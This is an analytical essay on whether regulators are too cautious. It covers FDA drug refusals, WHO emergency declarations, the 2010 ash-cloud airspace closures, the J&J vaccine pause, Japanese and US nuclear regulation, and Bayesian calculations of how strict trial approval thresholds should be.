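A recent online estimate holds the 1962 efficacy requirement responsible for about 102 million deaths between 1962 and 2024, with a range of 37 to 214 million. It assumes that patients wait an average of 8.2 years after a drug has passed its first safety tests, and it counts the deaths of people who might have been saved in that time. A total of this kind should be worked out roughly as follows:

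deaths from delay = (deaths the drug prevents each year beyond the best existing treatment) × (years of avoidable delay) × (share of patients who would have taken it) − (deaths from bad drugs that the same delay kept out)

The estimate favors the critics at every step. The 8.2 years include the middle and late trials as well as the FDA's review, which assumes that nobody would have run those trials without the law. They are also an average over all drugs, although the drugs that save the most lives often get through trials and review fastest. AZT took about 20 months from its first human patient to approval. Dividing 102 million by 8.2 years implies that the drugs in question prevent about 12.4 million deaths a year, roughly a fifth of all deaths in the world. Much of that benefit would have to be in countries where the FDA has no authority and where price, not approval, often determines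 who gets a medicine.

Failed drugs matter even more. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and after the first safety tests nobody knows which ones will. Suppose ten drugs for the same disease pass those tests, and one of them would save 1,000 lives a year if every patient took it. The graveyard total for an eight-year delay would be 8,000 lives. But if all ten had gone on sale at once and patients had divided evenly among them, the good drug would have saved 100 lives a year, or 800 in all. Suppose also that each of the other nine would kill 50 people a year if every patient took it. With a tenth of the patients each, those nine would together have killed 45 people a year, or 360 over the eight years. The net loss from the delay would then be 440 lives, about a twentieth of the graveyard total.

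Doctors would learn something from experience and move patients towards the good drug, so the real loss in this example would be more than 440. But doctors might learn slowly, because few patients will join a trial in which they may get a placebo if they can buy the drug at a pharmacy.

Existing treatments reduce the total further. Americans who lacked timolol could have taken propranolol, and delaying the fifth drug of a kind does far less harm than delaying the first. Outlook Therapeutics' eye drug is a current example. The FDA has refused it three times although it is on sale in Europe, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Corcept and Outlook Filings, Crushing Stock Prices*. It is a version of bevacizumab, a cancer medicine that American eye doctors already use off-label for the same disease.

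The online estimate is described as a lower bound since it leaves out drugs that nobody developed because of the cost. Peltzman's and Grabowski's work suggests that this omission could be large. But the estimate's other assumptions push the figure up by an unknown and probably greater amount, so it can't be treated as a lower bound. The wide range doesn't solve this problem, because it reflects uncertainty about the inputs and not about whether the method is right.

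### Contested refusals in 2025 and 2026

In the year and a half after Marty Makary became FDA commissioner in 2025, the agency refused a series of drugs whose makers had expected approval. The makers, patients and investors objected loudly.

The longest dispute was over RP1, a modified virus from the company Replimune that attacks melanoma, a skin cancer. All 140 patients in its trial took RP1 with Opdivo, an approved drug, after drugs of that type had stopped working for them. The FDA refused RP1 in July 2025 and again in April 2026, partly because the trial had no comparison group, so the agency could not tell how much of the effect was due to RP1. According to CBS News' *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, doctors called the second refusal devastating, the Wall Street Journal attacked it in an editorial, and Replimune laid off more than half its staff. But other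 oncologists and analysts thought the FDA's concerns were legitimate and said the company had ignored repeated advice to change the trial.

One doctor told CBS News that RP1 might save as many as 2,500 of the 8,500 Americans expected to die of melanoma that year. This has the usual weakness of estimates of lives lost to regulatory delay, since it treats a shrinking tumour as a life saved. BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* reports that 24.2% of patients responded and that the median response lasted 14.1 months. The company also reported that nearly half the patients were alive after three years, but nobody knows how many would have been alive without RP1.

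In August 2026, the FDA gave accelerated approval to RP1, Replimune's melanoma drug, after outside advisers voted 10 to 3 in favour. Citing an internal memo, BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that the agency's own reviewers had agreed to refuse RP1 a third time, but a senior official overruled them. A larger trial should give its first results in September 2030, so if RP1 doesn't work, patients could take it for four years before anyone can show that. But refusal might have bankrupted Replimune before the trial finished, even if the drug works.

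Protest did not always succeed. In November 2026 the FDA refused deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for the second time. The company's shares fell by nearly 80%, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. Advisers had voted 9 to 3 against the therapy. The FDA and Capricor analysed the same 106-patient trial under different versions of the statistical plan and disagreed about whether it had succeeded. In a rare step, the FDA also publicly alleged serious problems with the trial's data. Capricor denied the problems and said the FDA had admitted that its statement wrongly referred to a letter the agency had never sent (BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*).

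Other refusals depended on how much evidence the FDA considered enough. Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disease lowered the level of a harmful substance by 40%, and the FDA agreed that the trial had met its goal. But patients whose levels fell more did not tolerate sunlight any better, and sunlight causes their pain. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* reports that a trial measuring time in the sun was already under way, and that trial would produce the missing evidence during the delay. Corcept's drug for a hormone disorder had beaten a placebo in one of two large trials, and the refusal halved the company's share price.

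### Rules and leadership in late 2026

The agency loosened some requirements and tightened others. Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for vaccines and other biological products, promised to require only one main trial instead of the customary two, though exceptions were already common. In 2026 the FDA also issued guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Kesselheim told CBS News that the agency seemed to want less evidence for drugs while making vaccines harder to approve. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said its standards had been "swinging in every conceivable direction". If fear of blame for approvals had driven these changes, the agency would have leaned more consistently towards refusal.

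Review times are equally hard to summarise. Makary's voucher scheme offered decisions within one or two months for products that served "national priorities". Disc's decision took about four months, still much less than the normal ten or twelve. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported on 12 November that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme. The FDA had meanwhile lost an estimated 15% of its staff, which threatens the faster reviews that user fees had paid for.

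The FDA had also lost much of its leadership. Prasad and Makary both left in May 2026, and the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, on 16 November. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the agency, blamed its troubles on staff cuts, unfilled posts and political interference (Lupkin, 2026, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*). Two weeks later the administration named Sara Brenner as acting commissioner. She had helped delay a Covid vaccine in 2025 and had also helped run the voucher scheme, which speeds up reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*.

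### Is a wrongful restriction still invisible?

For decades the public learned about most FDA refusals only from the firm that had applied. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 refusal letters with the firms' announcements and found that the announcements mentioned 14% of the agency's points. The firm had announced nothing in about one case in five. The FDA began to publish refusal letters in bulk in 2025, and then said it would release new ones promptly.

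That policy has been challenged and apparently interrupted. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, a report by a society of regulatory specialists, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the agency's own rules. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* dates a pause in prompt publication to April 2026, and in November Liu still described disclosures as apparently paused. Yet by 2 December the FDA had posted its letters to Capricor and to Summit Therapeutics, whose lung cancer drug it had refused on 13 November. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, reports that Summit complained of having to show longer survival, which no approved treatment for those patients had done. Because the letter is public, outsiders can check the company's account of the refusal against the agency's.

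When the FDA refuses a finished product that has organised patients behind it, the public now notices, and the officials responsible can expect to be blamed. That blame is a poor guide to whether the refusal was wrong. Capricor's shares would have fallen just as far if deramiocel were useless, because investors lose money whether or not the drug works. The protests over RP1 were loudest while nobody knew whether it prolonged life, and they may have helped either to rescue a useful drug or to bring about a mistake.

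Published refusal letters do not cover the products that firms abandon before applying, and a refusal may lead firms to abandon more of them. The Wall Street Journal predicted that the RP1 decision would discourage investment in new drugs. The decision may have done so, but the FDA has no letter to publish when an investor chooses to fund something else.

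## 2009 to 2026: false alarms and late alarms in other fields

Officials outside drug regulation also have to balance the risks of raising an alarm too early and raising it too late. Critics have called the World Health Organization (WHO), European aviation authorities, American vaccine officials and nuclear regulators too cautious. Some relaxed their rules within days, while others took decades.

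### The influenza pandemic of 2009

Since 2007 the WHO's director-general has had the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", on the advice of a committee of outside experts. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, could spread disease between countries and may need a coordinated response. Margaret Chan, then the director-general, made the first declaration on 25 April 2009, over a new strain of influenza known as swine flu. On 11 June, with cases in 74 countries, she also declared a pandemic, the top level of a separate six-phase scale.

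The pandemic scale measured how far a virus had spread but did not measure how many of the people it infected died. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, which took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic. The number of countries affected therefore committed governments to spending, even though the value of that spending depended on how deadly the virus was. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people.

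The virus turned out to be mild for most people, and politicians complained about the cost of the response. A German member of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly tabled a motion entitled "Faked pandemics". In the report that followed, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) accused the WHO of causing waste and unjustified fear. Flynn also objected that the WHO would not name the members of its expert committee or publish their interests, so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to vaccine makers. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO's senior influenza official, had told the assembly that officials could not wait until many people were dying, and that if prevention worked, "no-one will die, no-one will notice anything" (KFF's *WHO Addresses Handling Of H1N1 At Council Of Europe Meeting*).

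A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, head of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of malfeasance in WHO's pandemic response, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. In its full report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee described a conviction among public health officials that it is better to "err on the side of safety" when the harm could be serious. The committee did not assess whether the response had been worth its cost, so it could not judge how cautious officials should have been.

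When Chan declared the pandemic in June 2009, nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and the early reports from Mexico were frightening. The pandemic's later mildness does not prove that she declared it too readily. The death toll was also higher than the official count Flynn gave, which was about 17,900 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Dawood and colleagues later estimated in the Lancet Infectious Diseases (2012) that about 284,500 people had died, most of them under 65. The critics had a better argument about what happened after the declaration. Flynn complained that the WHO was slow to revise its view as evidence of mildness accumulated, and Chan did not declare the pandemic over until August 2010.

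### Ebola in 2014

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In mid-April one of its specialists told headquarters in Geneva that known cases were "the tip of an iceberg", and by early June the outbreak was the largest on record. Senior staff in Africa then proposed declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who ran the WHO's department for epidemic diseases, advised against it, and on 10 June she, Fukuda and others warned Chan that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The Associated Press obtained the emails and memos and published them in 2015, in a story that CBS News ran as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

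This time the complaints came from aid workers, especially Médecins Sans Frontières, whose warnings the WHO had publicly contradicted. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts reporting to the WHO, called the delay "significant and unjustifiable". The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

Officials had some reason to fear a declaration. More than 40 countries later imposed travel and trade restrictions beyond what the WHO had recommended, which hurt the affected economies and kept out medical staff and supplies. Briand told the Associated Press that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". A false alarm would therefore have done serious harm, not just embarrassed officials. But restrictions would have done roughly the same harm in June as in August, when the epidemic was much larger.

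### Did the first criticism cause the second?

The WHO may have hesitated over Ebola in 2014 because it had been punished for a false alarm in 2009. Peter Piot, who helped discover the Ebola virus, suggested in October 2014 that the agency might have been scarred by the earlier experience (Canadian Underwriter's *UN document admits WHO badly fumbled response to Ebola* (2014)). An NZ Herald report claimed that internal memos showed the WHO feared being criticised again if the outbreak proved mild.

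The published evidence supports a weaker claim. The interim panel listed the earlier criticism as one of many causes of the delay. Others were poor surveillance, governments that denied or hid cases, conflicting definitions of a case, reluctance to challenge member states, and the small size of earlier Ebola outbreaks. The reasons that the Associated Press found in the emails did not concern 2009. They were the anger of African governments, damage to their economies, and disruption of the pilgrimage to Mecca. A WHO spokeswoman said that "political considerations did not play a role" (CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*), but this is hard to reconcile with the memo of 10 June.

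Chan had also declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, when she was supposedly too afraid to declare one. That counts against a general fear of raising alarms, though not decisively, because few people were likely to accuse the WHO of exaggerating a disease it had been fighting for decades with a vaccine and committed donors.

Many specialists misjudged the outbreak. Ebola had never caused a large urban epidemic, new cases dipped in late April and May, and Guinea's health minister told the WHO's annual assembly that the results were encouraging. By early May the WHO had already sent 113 experts to the region, compared with the usual two to five in earlier outbreaks. Budget cuts had also shrunk its outbreak department. An agency that had not gone through 2009 could have made most of the same mistakes.

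The criticism of 2009 may have added to the delay, but there is much better evidence that fear of offending governments did. Governments fund the WHO and can restrict its powers, and in June 2014 they could complain at once. The people who would die if the alarm came late could not, because they did not yet know who they were. Leaver's "minimal squawk" model predicts roughly this behaviour.

*Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a standing committee, protected from political pressure, decide when to declare an emergency. The interim panel wanted an intermediate level of alert, since the director-general could only declare a full emergency or nothing. Neither change had been made by the next large Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The expert committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019,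 almost a year after the outbreak began.

In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the WHO waited another week before declaring an emergency on 30 January. Many governments then did little. *Psychological and behavioral responses to the declaration of COVID-19 as a pandemic* cites an independent panel that called February 2020 "a lost month". In July 2022 Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although most of his committee opposed it. Since 2009 the WHO has raised some alarms quickly and others slowly, which is hard to explain by a lasting lesson from swine flu.

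### Volcanic ash over Europe in 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. A British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines over Indonesia in 1982, and a KLM jumbo lost all four over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, told pilots and controllers to avoid ash altogether.

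Aircraft can easily avoid volcanic ash when the volcano is under a remote air route. But on 14 April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over some of the busiest airspace in the world and stayed there. Kelleher (2010), the head of airworthiness at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), says in *Report of Proceedings* that the "zero tolerance" in ICAO's advice led directly to the airspace closures. The CAA maintained that it had no alternative under the guidance.

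The zero limit made sense when aircraft could fly around the ash, because even a tiny chance of losing an aircraft justifies a detour that uses a little more fuel. Over northern Europe there was no clear air to divert to, so the same rule meant cancelling almost all flights. *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* (Haines, 2010) explains that the guidance had assumed there would be flight paths around the ash. The danger from ash had not changed, but avoiding it now caused far more disruption, so a false alarm led to much greater losses.

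Airlines immediately complained that the authorities were overestimating the risk, and several flew test flights to prove it. Airport Technology reports that the closures affected about ten million passengers and cost airlines $2.2 billion. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated the total economic loss at nearly $5 billion. If society would pay $3 billion to prevent the loss of an airliner with 300 people on board, the closures were worthwhile only if they prevented one to two such crashes.

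Airline pressure alone could not reopen the airspace, because someone had to say how much ash was safe. According to a study described by Breaking Travel News, only the engine manufacturers could determine what their engines would tolerate, and they took several days to agree to a change. They had good reason to hesitate, because a manufacturer that named a safe level would share the blame if a plane crashed in ash below that level, but would lose little from a few more days of cancelled flights.

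On 20 April the CAA adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, and flights resumed after six days of closure. Airlines had to assess the risks themselves, inspect their aircraft for damage, and keep 60 miles away from denser ash. FlightGlobal reports that the authorities removed this buffer zone after more experience of flying near the plume. In May the CAA let airlines fly in ash of up to 4 milligrams per cubic metre if they could make a safety case.

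It is still unclear how much of the closure was necessary. BBC News (2010) reported that early research flights had measured a peak of 0.4 milligrams, a fifth of the new limit. But those flights sampled only part of the plume over four days, and the limit was only a day old. In a 2011 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Gislason and colleagues found that ash from the early explosive phase was unusually fine, sharp and abrasive, and concluded that the authorities' concern had been justified.

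When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, officials used the new zones. CAA's *A history of ash and aviation* says that the disruption lasted only a few days and was much less widespread. Airlines cancelled about 900 flights, compared with roughly 100,000 the year before. The improvement was partly luck, because the ash from Grímsvötn was coarser and fell out of the air sooner. No airliner has crashed because of the relaxed limits, which suggests that the zero limit was too strict for crowded airspace. However, large ash clouds over Europe have been too rare since then to test the relaxed limits thoroughly.

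### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare combination of low platelets and blood clots, most of them in the brain, and one had died. Americans had received nearly seven million doses. The agencies had no numerical threshold for a pause and said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution".

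Six cases in seven million is fewer than one in a million, but all six were in one group, and officials expected to find more once doctors knew what to look for. Doctors also needed to know quickly because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Officials could have warned them without stopping vaccinations, but the pause also gave officials time to count cases before more people were exposed.

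Ten days later the agencies knew of 15 cases and three deaths among nearly eight million people. The CDC's advisers compared the vaccine's benefits and risks, assuming that people would otherwise go unvaccinated:

| For each million doses given to | Covid deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 394 | 1 |

The vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks for older women, but the balance was much closer for younger women, although the vaccine would also have kept 297 of each million out of hospital and most of the clotting patients survived. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume use for all adults, and the agencies lifted the pause with a warning about younger women. On these figures, a pause limited to women under 50 would have protected almost everyone at risk.

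During the pause, most Americans could take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead, since both were plentiful. Johnson & Johnson had supplied fewer than one in twenty of the doses given so far. The pause delayed vaccination by a few days for people who could book another vaccine the same week. It affected homeless people, housebound patients and others whom clinics might reach only once more seriously, because Johnson & Johnson's was the only single-dose vaccine available.

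Critics, including economists and commentators who followed opinion polls, worried more about a lasting loss of confidence than about the ten-day pause itself. YouGov found that the share of Americans who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe fell from 52% to 37% after the pause was announced. In a survey later that month by the health research group KFF, 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for each of the other two vaccines. About a fifth of unvaccinated people told KFF that the news had changed their mind about vaccination in some way.

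The effect on vaccination itself is much less certain. Daily doses fell from a peak of about 3.4 million in the week of the pause to about 2 million a month later, but the most eager people had already had their doses, and clinics in many places had begun to run out of takers before the announcement. The pause applied nationwide, so no state can serve as a comparison. KFF found that the share of adults who were vaccinated or wanted a vaccine as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61% in March to 64% in April. The polls are good evidence that the pause damaged one vaccine's reputation, but they only weakly support the claim that it turned many people against all the vaccines.

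Officials also argued that visible caution would sustain trust. Petersen and colleagues tested a related idea in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), an experiment with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. People who read frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. The experiment compared ways of describing a vaccine, so it supports honesty about side effects more than stopping the injections.

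The agencies' next decision was milder. In June 2021, after reports of more than 1,000 possible cases of heart inflammation following the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, mostly in young men, they added a warning and let vaccination continue. Most of those patients recovered quickly, and suspending the two main vaccines would have halted the national campaign. The agencies became stricter with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The CDC recommended the other vaccines over it in December 2021, and the FDA restricted its use in May 2022, after nine confirmed deaths. A body applying the decision rule would also restrict a product more readily when a good substitute exists, so the contrast does not necessarily show fear of blame.

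### Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent five-member commission. The NRA issued much stricter standards the following July.

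Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and by May 2012 all of them had stopped. The first restart under the new standards was in August 2015, and only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2025. The NRA took twelve years to approve one reactor, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido.

In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart for the first time, saying it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor building. Geologists may never be able to settle whether such a fault is active, so requiring applicants to rule it out can permanently close a plant over a fault that will never move. But Tsuruga's operator had rewritten some of the geological data it submitted, and in January 2026 the NRA halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner, Chubu Electric, admitted possible manipulation of earthquake data. Giving applicants the benefit of the doubt would have meant relying on such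 data.

The reactor shutdowns probably caused deaths. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose, in some regions by more than a third. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used regional differences in price increases to estimate how higher prices affected deaths in cold weather. It concluded that people had heated their homes less, leading to at least 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of the population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity also raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

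Much of the harm in those years had causes other than the regulator, although critics cite such estimates against it. The NRA did not exist until September 2012 and had no standards to apply until July 2013. The reactors had already shut down for routine maintenance, and ministers and local governors would not let them restart. Governors and courts also caused some of the later delays. The NRA approved two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, in 2017. It then barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures, and the prefecture's governor did not consent to a restart until November 2025. Courts shut down other reactors that the NRA had approved.

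Neidell and his colleagues find that higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident did. But the accident had already happened, so the deaths from higher prices should instead be compared with the deaths a second accident might have caused if the reactors had run without the new protections, multiplied by the probability of such an accident. If the estimate of 4,600 deaths over four years is right, restarting all the reactors would have saved about 1,150 lives a year, a benefit that would be hard for any plausible risk of an accident to outweigh. The estimate is uncertain, and nuclear accidents also displace whole towns, but it suggests that Japan as a whole was too cautious, even if the NRA was responsible for only part of that caution.

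Energy prices caused the change of direction. Imported fuel became much more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for faster restarts. The 2013 safety standards stayed in place, but in 2023 parliament allowed reactors to exceed the previous sixty-year limit by not counting the years they had spent switched off. The NRA's members backed the accompanying safety rules by four votes to one, an unusual split for them. The dissenter complained that the change was not based on new safety findings.

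### New orders for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has attracted much the same criticism as the FDA. The commission charges applicants about $300 an hour for its staff's time, so a firm pays more the longer a review takes. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump accused the commission of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the downsides. According to the order, only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

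That number is a poor measure of strictness. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap gas, weak demand for electricity and disastrous construction projects stopped the others. In a 2020 study in the journal Joule, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision made up most of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused only part of that rise. But the count of licences, like the FDA's files, leaves out projects that nobody proposed.

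The NRC has also been too lenient. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The owner of a working plant can point to the money it loses each day the plant is idle, while the future customers of an unbuilt plant can't point to what they lose from a delay.

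Congress acted first on the complaints about caution. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy to society. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. The executive order went further, directing the commission to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. It set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and limited the fees the commission could recover for a review. It also directed the commission to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

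Reviews had begun to speed up before the order. The commission approved a small reactor design by NuScale in May 2025, ahead of schedule and within days of Trump signing the order. In March 2026 it granted a construction permit to TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, for an advanced reactor in Wyoming. The commission's staff had finished the safety review in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. A shorter review may reflect a better application, more staff or a lower standard, and the new plants will not provide evidence about their safety until they have run for years.

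The orders also changed who could blame the commissioners. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, which no president had done before. A commissioner who delays a reactor now risks losing the job at once, while a harmful approval might not come to light until long after the commissioner has left. Congress gave the FDA deadlines too, but it never made a refusal so risky for the job of the official who signed it. Asking a regulator to count benefits corrects an omission, but threatening its members could reverse the blame asymmetry.

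### When caution reverses

The bodies that changed course fastest were those whose caution had obvious and immediate costs.

| Cautious decision | When its costs became visible | Who bore them | First relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing European airspace | Within hours | Airlines and stranded passengers | Six days |
| Pausing the vaccine | Within days | Its maker and people who needed a single dose | Ten days |
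| Keeping Japanese reactors shut | Over several winters | Utilities and almost every household | About four years |
| Licensing American reactors slowly | Over decades | Developers and future customers | 2024 |

The cause of a loss is hard to dispute when the loss quickly follows a decision. A passenger stranded at an airport overnight knows which decision kept him there. But the deaths of Japanese people in cold homes appear only as a small excess in the mortality figures, which economists took several years to find.

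Organisation matters too, but it was not enough for Japan's utilities, which were among the best-organised companies in the country. They could not reopen their plants because Fukushima had destroyed the public's trust in them. Airlines were more persuasive in 2010 because they would lose their own aircraft if they were wrong, and because the engine makers could supply a specific ash limit to replace the limit of zero. In the United States, critics of the NRC gained powerful allies when technology companies began looking for electricity to run data centres.

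The vaccine pause ended quickly without a comparable campaign. The CDC's advisers met the day after it began, decided they needed more evidence, and met again nine days later with better figures. A temporary restriction with an early review date can end without a campaign by the people it harms, provided that new evidence arrives by that date. The NRA could have set a review date for Tsuruga 2, but another year of study probably would not have settled whether the fault was active.

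## 2015 to 2026: calculating how strict an approval rule should be

Critics and defenders of the FDA have mostly compared it with its own past or with agencies abroad, but since 2015 several economists and statisticians have tried to calculate how strict it should be. Much of this work concerns the 2.5% figure that appears in the plan of almost every large drug trial.

### The 2.5% limit

A useless drug can pass a trial if the patients who take it happen to do better than those on the placebo. Before a trial begins, the firm and the FDA agree on how large the difference must be to count as a success. By convention, they set it so that a useless drug would pass at most 2.5% of the time. (Researchers often call this the 5% level, because they also count differences that go against the drug.) The firm then recruits enough patients to give a good drug an 80% or 90% chance of passing. In *Is the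 FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) call these numbers somewhat arbitrary and say that medicine took them from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than rejecting a good drug.

A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, but the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs firms test. Suppose 100 drugs enter final trials and each good one has a 90% chance of passing. If half the drugs work, about 45 good ones and one useless one will pass, so roughly 3% of the approved drugs will be useless. If only ten work, nine good ones and about two useless ones will pass, and the useless share rises to 20%.

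The FDA's actual standard also varies. A useless drug has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing the customary two trials at the 2.5% level, but the agency has approved many drugs, especially for cancer, based on a single trial. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that the agency adjusts its standard for each drug, so that patients with few other treatments can get drugs that are more likely to fail.

### The limit that does the least harm

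Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked which limit would harm patients least. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, weighs the harm of each error by its probability, much like the basic rule for approving a single drug. But they apply it before the trial begins, to choose the limit and the number of patients together.

First they needed a value for the harm of refusing a good drug. They used the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death):

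severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

A year with mild anaemia counts as 0.005 of a year lost, and a year of terminal cancer without medication as 0.519. With American figures for 2010, the severity of pancreatic cancer is 0.71 and of prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gives 0.07 for people injured by medical treatment, which Montazerhodjat and Lo used as the harm that a useless drug with side effects does to each patient. Wrongly refusing a drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one. For prostate cancer, wrongly approving a drug is 1.4 times as bad as wrongly refusing one.

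The trial itself also does harm. If the drug is useless, the patients who receive it suffer its side effects for nothing. If it works, every extra patient delays its arrival for everybody else. Montazerhodjat and Lo put the cost of that delay, for each patient added to each half of the trial, at 0.004% of the total loss from refusing the drug. They also assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. The expected loss is then:

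expected loss = ½ × *c*₁ × (*a* × *N* + *n*) + ½ × *c*₂ × *N* × (*b* + 0.00004 × *n*)

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *n* is the number of patients in each half of the trial. The harm per patient is *c*₁ for a wrongful approval and *c*₂ for a wrongful refusal. A useless drug passes with probability *a*, and a good drug fails with probability *b*. A stricter limit lowers *a* but raises *b*. A larger trial can lower both, but it takes longer and exposes more patients to a drug that may be useless.

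For pancreatic cancer, the expected loss is lowest with 1,027 patients in each half of the trial and a limit of 27.9%. Under the usual 2.5% limit, a good drug would fail a trial of that size 19.1% of the time. Per 1,000 people with the disease, a wrongful approval does as much harm as 70 deaths, and a wrongful refusal as much as 710. Excluding harm during the trial, the expected loss under the 2.5% limit is ½ × (0.025 × 70 + 0.191 × 710), or about 69. With a limit of 27.9%, a good drug fails 1.2% of the time, and the loss drops to about 14.

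Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 leading causes of early death in the United States, including these:

| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 185,000 | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 2.8% |
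| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which were diabetes, chronic obstructive lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Those five account for about three quarters of all the cases in the study, counting people with two diseases twice, so an agency that applied the same limit to every disease would be too lax for most of the patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that it is "uninformed and vacuous" to call a regulator too conservative or too aggressive without specifying the burden of the disease.

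They also calculated what kind of disease the usual rules would suit. A trial with a 2.5% limit on the chance of passing an ineffective drug and a 90% chance of passing a good one would suit a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases.

Officials who feared only wrongful approvals would choose a limit that was too strict for every disease. A limit that is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others looks more like an inherited habit than a response to blame. The custom of asking for two trials fits the critics' theory better, because its limit of 1 in 1,600 is stricter than the best limit for any of the 25 diseases.

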